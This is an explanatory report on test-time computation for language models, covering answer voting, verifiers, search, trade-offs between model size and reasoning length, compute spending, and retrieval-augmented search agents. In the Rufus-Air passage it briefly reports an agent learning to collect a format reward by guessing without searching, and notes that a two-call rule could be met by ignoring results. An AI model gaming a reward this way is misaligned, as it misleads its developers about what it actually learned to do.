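Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain vote. Answers to which the model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

#### How many votes are really independent?

If the votes share errors, N votes count as only about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at ρ = 0.1, even a thousand votes count as about ten. Adding votes still makes the result more consistent, but on problems where the shared error makes a wrong answer the most likely one, the vote converges on that wrong answer.

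*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports negative correlations on mathematics problems and concludes that wrong answers scatter. Its correlation figures can't support that conclusion. The formula used estimates the model's success rate on a problem from the same votes whose correlation it measures, so for N votes it always gives −1/(N − 1), however the votes are split. That is −0.143 for eight votes and −0.5 for three, the values the paper reports.

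In Nitarach's contest results, a system that chose each answer by a vote among eight attempts averaged 39.3 out of 50 on olympiad-level mathematics over 21 runs. Prompting some of the eight attempts to work backwards or start with small cases gave scores between 38 and 40. Selecting the correct answer whenever it appeared among 20 attempts would have scored about 45.5. Part of that gap comes from the 12 extra attempts, and the rest comes from votes that chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

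Different models can share errors as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on multiple-choice questions and scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. Giving weaker models an equal vote must also have lowered the vote's score.

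### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier checks each candidate separately, so a correct answer can win even if it appears only once. The strongest verifiers are programs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so accuracy equals coverage. If the checker times out on a valid proof, the system can try again. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the user intended. Program tests are the next strongest. They check what the code does, but only on the inputs that someone thought to include.

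A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers sets a ceiling that no amount of sampling can raise. Suppose it passes every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then:

share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1 / 0.145, or about 69 per cent. If the software keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, the results are:

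| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 31% | almost 0% |

The ceiling depends on the model as well as the verifier. With the same verifier, it is 95 per cent for a model that is right half the time and 17 per cent for one that is right once in a hundred attempts. A better check raises it much more than extra samples do. If a second check also passed 5 per cent of wrong answers, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 98 per cent of the answers that passed both would be correct at p = 0.1. Real checks often miss the same errors, so the gain is often smaller in practice.

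Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed a limit to repeated sampling on short programming tasks. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from most models, used the ordinary tests in the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted solutions were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced such false positives more often, which limits how close repeated sampling can bring them to a stronger model's accuracy.

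Stroebl and colleagues also studied when to stop making attempts. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted up to eight for a wrong one that passed. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation carried no penalty. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few tries, so the tasks that need many tries are hard ones, on which a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The models are now old, but the formula can be used with newer ones.

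#### When the verifier is a model

For questions that no program can check, developers use a model as the judge or train one to score answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates is called best-of-N. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores highly, so accuracy can fall as N grows. Hariri and colleagues add that model judges tend to favour longer answers and to be influenced by the order of the candidates.

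Training can make a model a much better judge of its own work. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, had a model from ByteDance practise on about 160,000 programs that it had to label correct or incorrect, with test results as the reward. Of the programs it called correct, the share that really were rose from about 78 to 89 per cent. They then built a system that combines checking, revision and repeated sampling:

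1. The model writes a program.
2. It checks the program eight times, in separate samples.
3. If all eight verdicts are positive, work on this program stops. Otherwise the software picks one negative verdict at random, and the model revises the program using the reasoning in it.
4. The cycle runs for up to 16 rounds, in up to 16 independent threads.
5. The software returns the program with the most positive verdicts, preferring earlier rounds in a tie because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a good program.

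On 456 hard contest problems, a single attempt of about 60,000 tokens solved 34 per cent. At 160,000 tokens, repeated revision solved 49 per cent and independent attempts solved 45 per cent. Revision levelled off at 55 per cent around 500,000 tokens. Adding parallel threads raised the result to 61 per cent but used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 15 times as many.

Revision beat independent attempts here, unlike in the experiments with off-the-shelf models. This model had learned from test results to find faults, so its critiques contained information that a simple request to reconsider does not. Judging programs was still its weak point. With eight independent attempts and no revision, raising the number of verdicts per program from one to eight increased accuracy from about 43 to 48 per cent, while a perfect selector would have reached 54 per cent.

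### Search over partial solutions

Repeated sampling wastes computation when an attempt goes wrong early and the model finishes it anyway. Search methods score unfinished solutions, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, searches over individual reasoning steps. The model generates several possible next steps, a scorer rates them, and the software selects which to pursue. Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go, divides computation among branches based on the results of exploring each one so far.

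Checking each step as the model writes it can save computation. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries on average. Making 32 attempts takes 160 steps and gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one correct solution. With a perfect checker, the model could retry each wrong step before moving on, and would need ten steps on average.

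Few scorers used in step-by-step search can reliably recognise a correct partial solution. If the scorer rejects the right path 10 per cent of the time at each of five steps, the correct solution survives only 59 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it discards no answer before it is complete. Search works well for formal proof, since a proof assistant can reject an invalid step immediately. In ordinary prose, the scorer is usually another model that estimates whether an unfinished argument will succeed. Developers can train such scorers on human ratings of individual steps or on how often a step led to a correct answer.

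### The SELF-POT study

Most experiments with these methods cover only one kind of task, and few count the computation used to choose an answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) makes a broader comparison, using a benchmark called SELF-POT. The benchmark has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming contest problems, 160 errands in simulated phone and web apps, and 30 command-line tasks. The team fixed the test set before running any methods on it and left out every task that a model had seen during development.

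Five cheap reasoning models took part: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. One answer could use up to 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming, and 393,216 in the other two areas. The study calls this allowance B and compares four ways of working:

- **Direct:** the model answers once, with a limit of B.
- **Two candidates, limit 2B:** a rule that uses no model tokens picks one. In mathematics this is a vote. In programming it is the number of public examples passed, meaning the sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem.
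- **Three candidates and a judge, limit 4B:** the same model reads all three answers and names the best.
- **Critique and revision, limit 4B:** the model criticises its answer and revises it once if it finds a fault.

Actions in an app can't always be undone, so on errands and command-line jobs the model compared two or four plans and carried out only one. Instead of revising at the end, it reviewed its progress after every two turns. The study charged every call in dollars, including the judge's. The average changes from a single answer, in percentage points, were:

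| Area | Two candidates or plans | Judge (or four plans) | Revision or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App errands | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Only two models had a context window long enough for the study's revision method, so the last column is based on less evidence than the others.

#### Why the judge lost in programming

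Across five models and 100 programming problems, choosing between two candidates by public examples solved 31 cases that a single answer had missed, and lost none that it had solved. The judge had three candidates and twice the allowance, but gained 18 cases and lost 61. At least one of its candidates was correct in 457 of the 500 cases (91 per cent), but the system submitted a correct program in only 376. In 64 of the 81 cases where it missed an available correct program, the system submitted nothing because it had no valid choice to act on, often after the selection stage had failed to name a candidate.

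Yang and colleagues then applied other rules to the same saved programs. When they submitted the first available program whenever the judge failed to return one, the total rose from 376 to 437, and the loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6 at the same cost. When they dropped the judge and used public examples to choose among the three programs, the total was 453, a gain of 6.8 points, and the cost fell by 12 to 49 per cent depending on the model. In the 98 cases with both right and wrong programs to choose from, a right one was submitted 61 times with the judge, 78 times with the fallback rule and 94 times with the public examples.

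In mathematics there were no examples to run. On 292 complete sets of three answers, the judge with the fallback rule delivered 186 correct answers and a majority vote 182, a difference well within the margin of error. Voting cost 12 to 21 per cent less. (The two-candidate vote in the table could hardly have helped, since a tie went to the earlier answer.)

Revision had almost no effect on correctness. In 320 runs on mathematics and programming, it corrected two of 68 wrong submissions and lost two of 252 right ones. Token limits explain one change in each direction. One of the corrected answers had originally run out of tokens, and one correct program was lost because the software discarded it when the critique ran out of tokens.

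The results for app errands are harder to interpret. When MiniMax had to compare plans, 159 of its 160 runs broke down at some stage, often before carrying anything out, and GPT-OSS failed similarly in more than two-thirds of its runs. Those scores measure whether a model could follow the required format, so they don't show whether comparing plans is useful. DeepSeek's model did follow the procedure, and its periodic reviews cut its successes from 78 to 55.

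Each model tried each method only once per task, so the study can't show how much the results would vary between runs. The team devised the fallback and selection rules after seeing the original results and applied them to saved answers. No rule used the hidden grades to make its choice, but the rules still need to be tested in a fresh trial. The study also used at most three candidates per problem, so it can't show what happens with hundreds.

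#### The comparison with a stronger model

For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 answered every task once. It solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems at about 10 cents each. The best cheap system, DeepSeek's model with the judge, solved 52 at about 18 cents each, or 9 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak price. Opus also led by 148 to 82 on app errands and by 13 to 3 on the command line. In programming, DeepSeek's model solved 99 of 100 problems with a single answer to each, at 1.3 cents per problem, so it needed no extra computation. Opus solved 93 at 2.8 cents each, but six of its seven failures occurred because the grading system lacked numpy, a software library. With numpy installed, Opus also solved 99.

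## Can thinking longer replace a bigger model?

A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model, or train a smaller one and let it compute for longer on each question. The larger model costs more to train, but the smaller one may cost more per answer, so the cheaper choice depends on how many answers people will want. It also depends on whether the smaller model can reach the same answers at all.

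### Where the costs cross

Suppose a developer has 2 trillion training tokens and two candidate designs. A model with 100 billion parameters would answer a typical question in 1,000 tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters would need 30,000 tokens to answer equally well. At 6N operations per training token and 2N per answering token, the costs in FLOP are:

| | 100 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
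|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| One answer | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

The small model saves 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses 4 × 10¹⁴ more FLOP on each answer, so the extra computation exceeds the saving after about 2.7 billion answers. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, so a product that popular would pass the break-even point after three answers per user. A laboratory that used the model for only a few thousand research problems would stay far below that point.

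The same calculation works for any pair of models trained on the same amount of text. If the small model has M times fewer parameters and writes t times as many tokens, then:

break-even answers = 3 × training tokens × (M − 1) / (large model's tokens per answer × (t − M))

The formula applies only when t is greater than M. In the example, a small model that needed 10,000 tokens or fewer would never become more expensive than the larger one. At 11,000 tokens, the break-even point is 54 billion answers, and at 100,000 tokens it is 600 million.

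The example assumes that the small model can make up for its size by writing 30 times as much. It can do so only if it has been trained to make use of that many tokens and if more tokens help on the questions it is given.

### The matched-compute experiment

Later work on this trade-off builds on *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). On high-school competition mathematics, the paper compared Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model answered each question once, while the smaller one could use extra computation until both had used the same total computation for pretraining and answering.

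How much extra computation that allows depends on R, the number of tokens the larger model would write in its working life divided by the number of training tokens. The small model can multiply its answering compute by M + 3(M − 1)/R. With M = 14, the three loads in the study give:

| Answering load (R) | Compute the small model can use per answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times one plain answer |
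| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The compute saved by training the smaller model instead of the larger one is shared among its answers, so each answer gets less as people ask more questions. The compute available per answer falls towards 14 times what the smaller model normally uses, because the larger model is 14 times its size.

Snell and colleagues tried two ways of using a fixed amount of computation: training the small model to revise its own answers, and training a scorer to rate individual steps and guide a search. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model got them right in 2,048 attempts, then used whichever settings worked best at each level. A chain of revisions to one answer worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing settings by difficulty could match ordinary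 best-of-N sampling with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256.

On easy and medium questions, giving a small model extra computation generally worked better than using a larger model when there was little answering to do. When there was the most answering to do, the small model kept its advantage only on easy questions. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little, and the larger model was a better use of the computing budget.

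The coverage formula helps explain why difficulty matters so much. If the small model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in 63 attempts is 96 per cent. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is 0.6 per cent, and even 258 attempts raise it to only 2.5 per cent. A larger model may solve the same problem on its first try.

Several design choices favoured the small model. The final comparison sorted questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which a real user would not have, and did not count the computation for the 2,048 attempts used in that sorting. The larger model got no extra computation when answering, and it was trained on the same amount of text as the small one, contrary to the Chinchilla advice. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already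 has the knowledge it needs, so their result does not extend to questions where the small model lacks a fact.

The models are old, but the results still depend on the task. In SELF-POT, a cheap model did about as well as a stronger one in programming but not in the other three areas.

### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also use the compute saved by choosing a smaller model to train that model on more data. The Chinchilla results are usually taken to mean that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In the example above, the 100-billion-parameter model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the 10-billion-parameter model on 200. Training the small model on 20 trillion tokens would take as much compute as training the large one on 2 trillion, and might reduce the number of tokens or attempts the small model needs per answer. Training on well over 20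 tokens per parameter is called overtraining. Overtraining is a poor way to get the best model from a given amount of training compute, but the resulting model takes little compute to run.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how far to go when the developer plans to sample many answers to each question. They added a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula:

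L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

Here L measures error on a task, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts at each question. E is the error that would remain however large N, D and k became. Experiments determine the remaining constants. A developer minimises L while keeping 6ND within the training budget and 2Nk within the answering budget, which the study measures per token. A model half the size can therefore make twice as many attempts.

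A second version of the method predicts coverage directly and accounts for how much questions vary in difficulty. Under both versions, the recommended model is much smaller and trained on much more text than under the Chinchilla rule.

The team fitted the formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had overtrained themselves. When they fitted the formulas to only the other 85 and used them to predict the results of those 21, the average error was 2.8 per cent for the first version and 8.4 per cent for the second.

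One comparison used LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. A model with 37 million parameters got the right word in at least one attempt on 49.9 per cent of passages. The best model from the conventional set, with 455 million parameters, did so on 27.3 per cent. Both had the same compute budgets for training and answering. Those budgets imply that the small model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts at each passage, while the larger one trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and had two attempts.

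Overtrained models won on all eight tasks, though some of the wins mean little. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14 per cent and the conventional model 0.07 per cent. On five other tasks, the conventional model had 901 million parameters and at this budget would have seen only about five tokens per parameter, far fewer than under the Chinchilla rule. The overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the tasks. With one form of fine-tuning, the best overtrained model scored 56.1 per cent on SciQ, another set of science questions, and the conventional model scored 29.0 per cent. The best amount of overtraining according to the formulas was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

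All of these scores measure coverage, and no program can reliably pick the right one of 27 guesses at a missing word. An imperfect selector would probably reduce the small model's advantage, because the small model produces more candidates to choose from. The experiments also only include models of up to 901 million parameters, and they test repeated short answers, not long chains of thought.

Developers were overtraining small models before anyone had this formula, mainly to make them cheap to serve. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2-9B on 8 trillion, or about 890 per parameter. These are roughly 14 and 44 times the Chinchilla rule. (The appendix by Roberts and colleagues describes 290 and 889 as multiples of the recommended ratio, but they are the numbers of tokens per parameter.)

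### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

The example at the start assumed that a larger model can answer in fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets were properly nested, determined whether a string contained an even number of ones, and found the item at a given position in a list. The researchers made each task harder by lengthening the input from 2 items to 500. They generated 100 problems at each length and allowed up to 75,000 tokens per answer.

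Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as the input grew:

accuracy = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

In this formula, n is the length of the input and ν, the measure of capability, is the length scale over which accuracy decays. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.61, so capability grew more slowly than size. Returns also diminished on the other tasks.

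These figures give a rough idea of when repeated attempts can replace size. If accuracy starts at 100 per cent and can fall to zero, the largest model adds 100 numbers correctly 76 per cent of the time, and the smallest about 2 per cent. If their answers are the same length, one from the largest model takes as much compute as 47 from the smallest, and 47 attempts give the smallest a 66 per cent chance of at least one correct total. With 200 numbers, the largest model is right 58 per cent of the time, but 47 attempts give the smallest only about a 2 per cent chance of at least one correct total.

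The larger models did not write systematically shorter solutions. When the task was to find an item in a list, doubling the list's length made correct answers 43 to 48 per cent longer at every model size, and the number of parameters had no clear effect. Larger models used slightly more tokens on the brackets task at two of the three sampling settings, and perhaps slightly fewer on the even-or-odd task. Laber and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step solution needs a certain number of operations whichever model carries it out, and that current training does not explicitly reward short answers.

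*When2Think* (2026), by contrast, found that Olmo-3 models with 7 billion parameters used more tokens than those with 32 billion but were much less accurate. In another comparison, reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters used more tokens than those with 7 billion. The paper attributes the extra tokens to small models writing long chains of reasoning to compensate for limited capacity. At the same size, models trained with reinforcement learning used more tokens than models trained on examples.

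The two results are compatible. Laber and colleagues counted tokens only in correct answers, which leaves out a small model's long failed attempts at problems it cannot solve, though a user pays for those too. Their evidence also comes from only one family of models and four simple tasks. The five models have different base models and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), and these differences could hide a modest effect of size.

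If the result holds more widely, it changes the opening example. Suppose each model needed 1,000 tokens for any question it could solve. The small model would then be ten times cheaper on the questions both could solve, and the only reason to pay for the large one would be to answer questions the small one could not.

### Is computation moving from training to answering?

If developers were replacing larger models with longer thinking, answering should take a growing share of their computation, as it has at OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion, or about 31 per cent of the total, on answering, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between answering and R&D, which includes training. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025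 and $2.7 billion on answering, according to Epoch AI, which derived the second figure from Anthropic's reported revenue and profit margin.

The computing power used for research and training can grow even as its share of the total falls. OpenAI's total capacity grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If the share for research and development fell from 69 to 50 per cent over that time, the amount still more than tripled. The computing power used for answering grew faster, but part of that growth must have come from new users and products, and the figures do not show how much came from longer reasoning.

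Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small fraction of spending on research and development compute. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run is therefore weak evidence that a company is investing less in training overall. At the time, Epoch AI expected the final run for OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute again, once the company had learned to scale up post-training.

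Total spending on compute has kept rising in 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Neither figure separates the cost of training models from the cost of running them to answer queries.

Chip sales give some indirect evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over a recent year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. But developers can also use much of this hardware for training, so the capacity for answering doesn't show how much computing is used for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for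 tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The price of an answer of a given quality has fallen rapidly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. The rate depends heavily on the test and the method. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year for 2024 AIME problems to a thousandfold a year for tokens at some levels of performance.

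Falling prices do not show that computation is moving away from training. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of training as well as answering, so they do not change the break-even point in the opening example. Training may also account for some of the fall, when a newer model reaches an old score with fewer parameters or tokens. Roodman and Bye also suggest that a company can charge a premium when it first reaches a level of performance, until competitors catch up. Prices fall about 66 per cent a quarter at first, and about 32 per cent two years later.

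There is also reason to expect developers to keep using compute for both training and answering. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that they should use similar amounts for each, because one can substitute for the other. Suppose that ten times more compute per answer allows ten times less compute in training. A company that uses 100 units on training and 1 on answering can move to 10 and 10, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. Moving further, to 1 and 100, would bring the total back to 101. The case for an even split depends on this exchange rate, and Snell and colleagues' results suggest that extra compute per answer replaces much less training compute on hard problems.

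Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear. Much of the work is generating answers, which companies count as training even though the model does the same thing when it answers a customer. R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each training step, or about 5.3 million over the whole run. By the 2N and 6N rules, generating an answer takes a third as much arithmetic as updating the weights on it. But generation can occupy the chips for longer than the arithmetic alone would require, because the model writes one token at a time.

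Snell and colleagues expected developers to train models on the improved answers that extra computation produces. The computation spent on a hard question would then help answer others, because the next version of the model might solve similar questions in fewer tokens. The answering load is also low in this setting, since the model writes far fewer tokens than it read in pretraining, and Snell and colleagues' results favour a small model that thinks for longer when the load is low.

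## How do models look things up while answering?

Reasoning for longer cannot give a model facts missing from its weights, so the model has to look them up, either once before it starts to write or repeatedly as it reasons.

### Fetching once

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually works like this:

1. Software splits every document in a collection into short passages.
2. It builds an index. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. For a vector index, a small neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
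3. When a question arrives, the software finds passages that match it. Keyword matching gives most weight to rare words, so it works well for names and serial numbers. Vector matching can connect "heart attack" with a passage that mentions only "myocardial infarction".
4. A slower, more precise model reranks the best matches.
5. The software puts the top passages into the model's context with the question, and the model writes its answer.

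Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the system that gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and used vector matching without a reranker. The model considered each of the top passages separately, and a sum combined the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

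Suppose the retriever gives three passages probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After reading each one, the model gives a certain answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The answer's total probability is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.53. A passage adds much to the total only if the retriever ranks it highly and the model can get the answer from it. Training on question-answer pairs adjusts the question encoder as well as the answering model, so the retriever learns to favour passages that lead to right answers. Most systems now skip the sum and put all the passages into the context together.

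On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the RAG system answered 44.5 per cent correctly with a generator of 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval answered 34.5 per cent correctly. The RAG system was still right 11.8 per cent of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so a correct answer does not prove that retrieval supplied it.

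*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the pipeline. Its passages are up to 1,024 tokens long and overlap by a quarter, so a sentence near the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. Vector matching selects 300 passages. For each of these, the reranker finds the closest match in the passage to each query token and adds up the match scores. It then keeps the ten passages with the highest totals. Matching token by token is more precise than comparing one vector for the whole query with one for the whole passage, but it is too slow to run on millions of passages.

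### Searching in a loop

A single retrieval can fail when the question lacks the words needed to find the answer. Take the question "How old was the architect of the Sydney Opera House when the building opened?" Passages about the building may name the architect without giving a date of birth. A search agent could proceed as follows:

1. It reasons that it needs the architect's name, the architect's date of birth and the date of the opening.
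2. It searches for "Sydney Opera House architect opening date" and reads that Jørn Utzon designed the building, which opened on 20 October 1973.
3. It still lacks a date of birth, so it searches for "Jørn Utzon born" and finds 9 April 1918.
4. It works out that Utzon had turned 55 that April, decides that it needs nothing more, and answers "55".

The agent could not have written its second query without the name from the first result.

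*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model searches while answering. The model writes its query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses the model, runs the search, pastes the top three passages into the context and lets the model continue. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts an instruction to rethink. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

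### Training with a reward for the final answer

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model gets no examples of when to search or what to type. *ReSearch* (2025) takes the same approach and also gives the model no examples of reasoning steps to imitate.

Search complicates training because each attempt now includes text the model did not write. If the algorithm trained on this text like the rest, it would also make the model more or less likely to produce the wording of Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the retrieved tokens from the update, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3 to 43.1 per cent.

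They tested the model on seven sets of questions, four of which require combining several facts. The averages, in per cent, were:

| | Three general sets | Four multi-step sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.7 | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| RAG, one retrieval | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |

Search-R1's lead over RAG was twice as large on the multi-step questions, where a later query often depends on an earlier result. The comparison favours Search-R1 somewhat, because the RAG model had no training on these kinds of questions. But training without search helped much less, so neither retrieval nor training alone explains the multi-step result.

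*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a more recent agent, which could make up to 100 tool calls per question. The team started with about 36,600 questions and first removed the roughly one quarter that the model could answer with its tools switched off. From the rest, they kept only the questions that the model solved one to three times in eight attempts with tools, which left about 2,200.

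A judge model scored each final answer from 0 to 1. An attempt could earn a positive reward only if it included at least two successful tool calls. At first, the team also gave a small bonus for answers in the required format, but removed it after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching. A model can still satisfy the two-call rule by running two searches, ignoring the results and answering from memory.

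DeepSeek's advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which caused trouble when an unreliable judge gave partial credit. If one attempt in 16 scores 0.1 and the others score 0, that attempt gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1, so a small grading error becomes a strong training signal. Chang and colleagues dropped the division, and in a paired test the version without it did better at every matched evaluation.

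Long searches became more productive during training. The number of attempts with more than 45 tool calls rose from 49 in one sample to 133 in a later one, and the share of these that earned a high reward rose from 24 to 43 per cent. The score on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of about 1,200 questions with short, hard-to-find answers, rose modestly, from 34.2 to 37.2 per cent.

### Dividing the work

A deep research agent writes a long report with citations, and developers often divide this work among several copies of a model or several different models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system the company used in 2025. A lead agent breaks the request into parts and starts several subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window and returns only its main findings. The lead agent decides whether to request more research and then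 writes the report. Once the report is written, a separate agent compares it with the documents and inserts citations.

A lead agent needs to give its subagents detailed instructions. When Anthropic's lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic began specifying an objective, an output format and clear limits for each subagent. Early versions had also started 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules that called for one agent and three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

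On an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from extra computation, which the comparison did not hold constant.

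### When the context window fills up

Search results normally stay in an agent's context for the rest of the task. If each search returns ten passages of 1,024 tokens, twenty searches fill a 200,000-token context window. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to external memory at the start, because the system cuts off anything beyond that limit.

CORE reduces how much text enters the context by returning only the part of each of the ten passages that best matches the query. Each part is about 100 tokens long, so twenty searches take up roughly 20,000 tokens. The agent can ask for the surrounding text when a snippet is too short to be useful, and the harness replaces repeated snippets with brief references. Vuong and colleagues compared CORE with two other open harnesses, using three models and three benchmarks, and CORE had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

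Other systems shorten what is already in the context. ReSum summarises the history at intervals, and IterResearch rebuilds the context around a growing report at each step. Some harnesses replace old search results with placeholders, although Vuong and colleagues note that the effect on accuracy depends on the model and the retriever. All of these methods can discard a detail that later becomes important.

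*Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the findings in a graph. A Navigator agent plans the work and writes the answer, while Searcher agents browse the web. The Navigator records each finding with its web address, and links each tentative claim to the findings that support or contradict it. It then looks for unsupported claims, contradictions and neglected parts of the question, and sends more Searchers to deal with them. Before answering, it clears its context and works only from the question and a summary of the graph. In the largest runs, the Searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question and the summary took up 21,500 tokens.

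### How much does more searching help?

Researchers measure search effort by counting turns, tokens or tool calls. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counts tool calls. By any of these measures, agents usually find more answers when they search more, up to a point.

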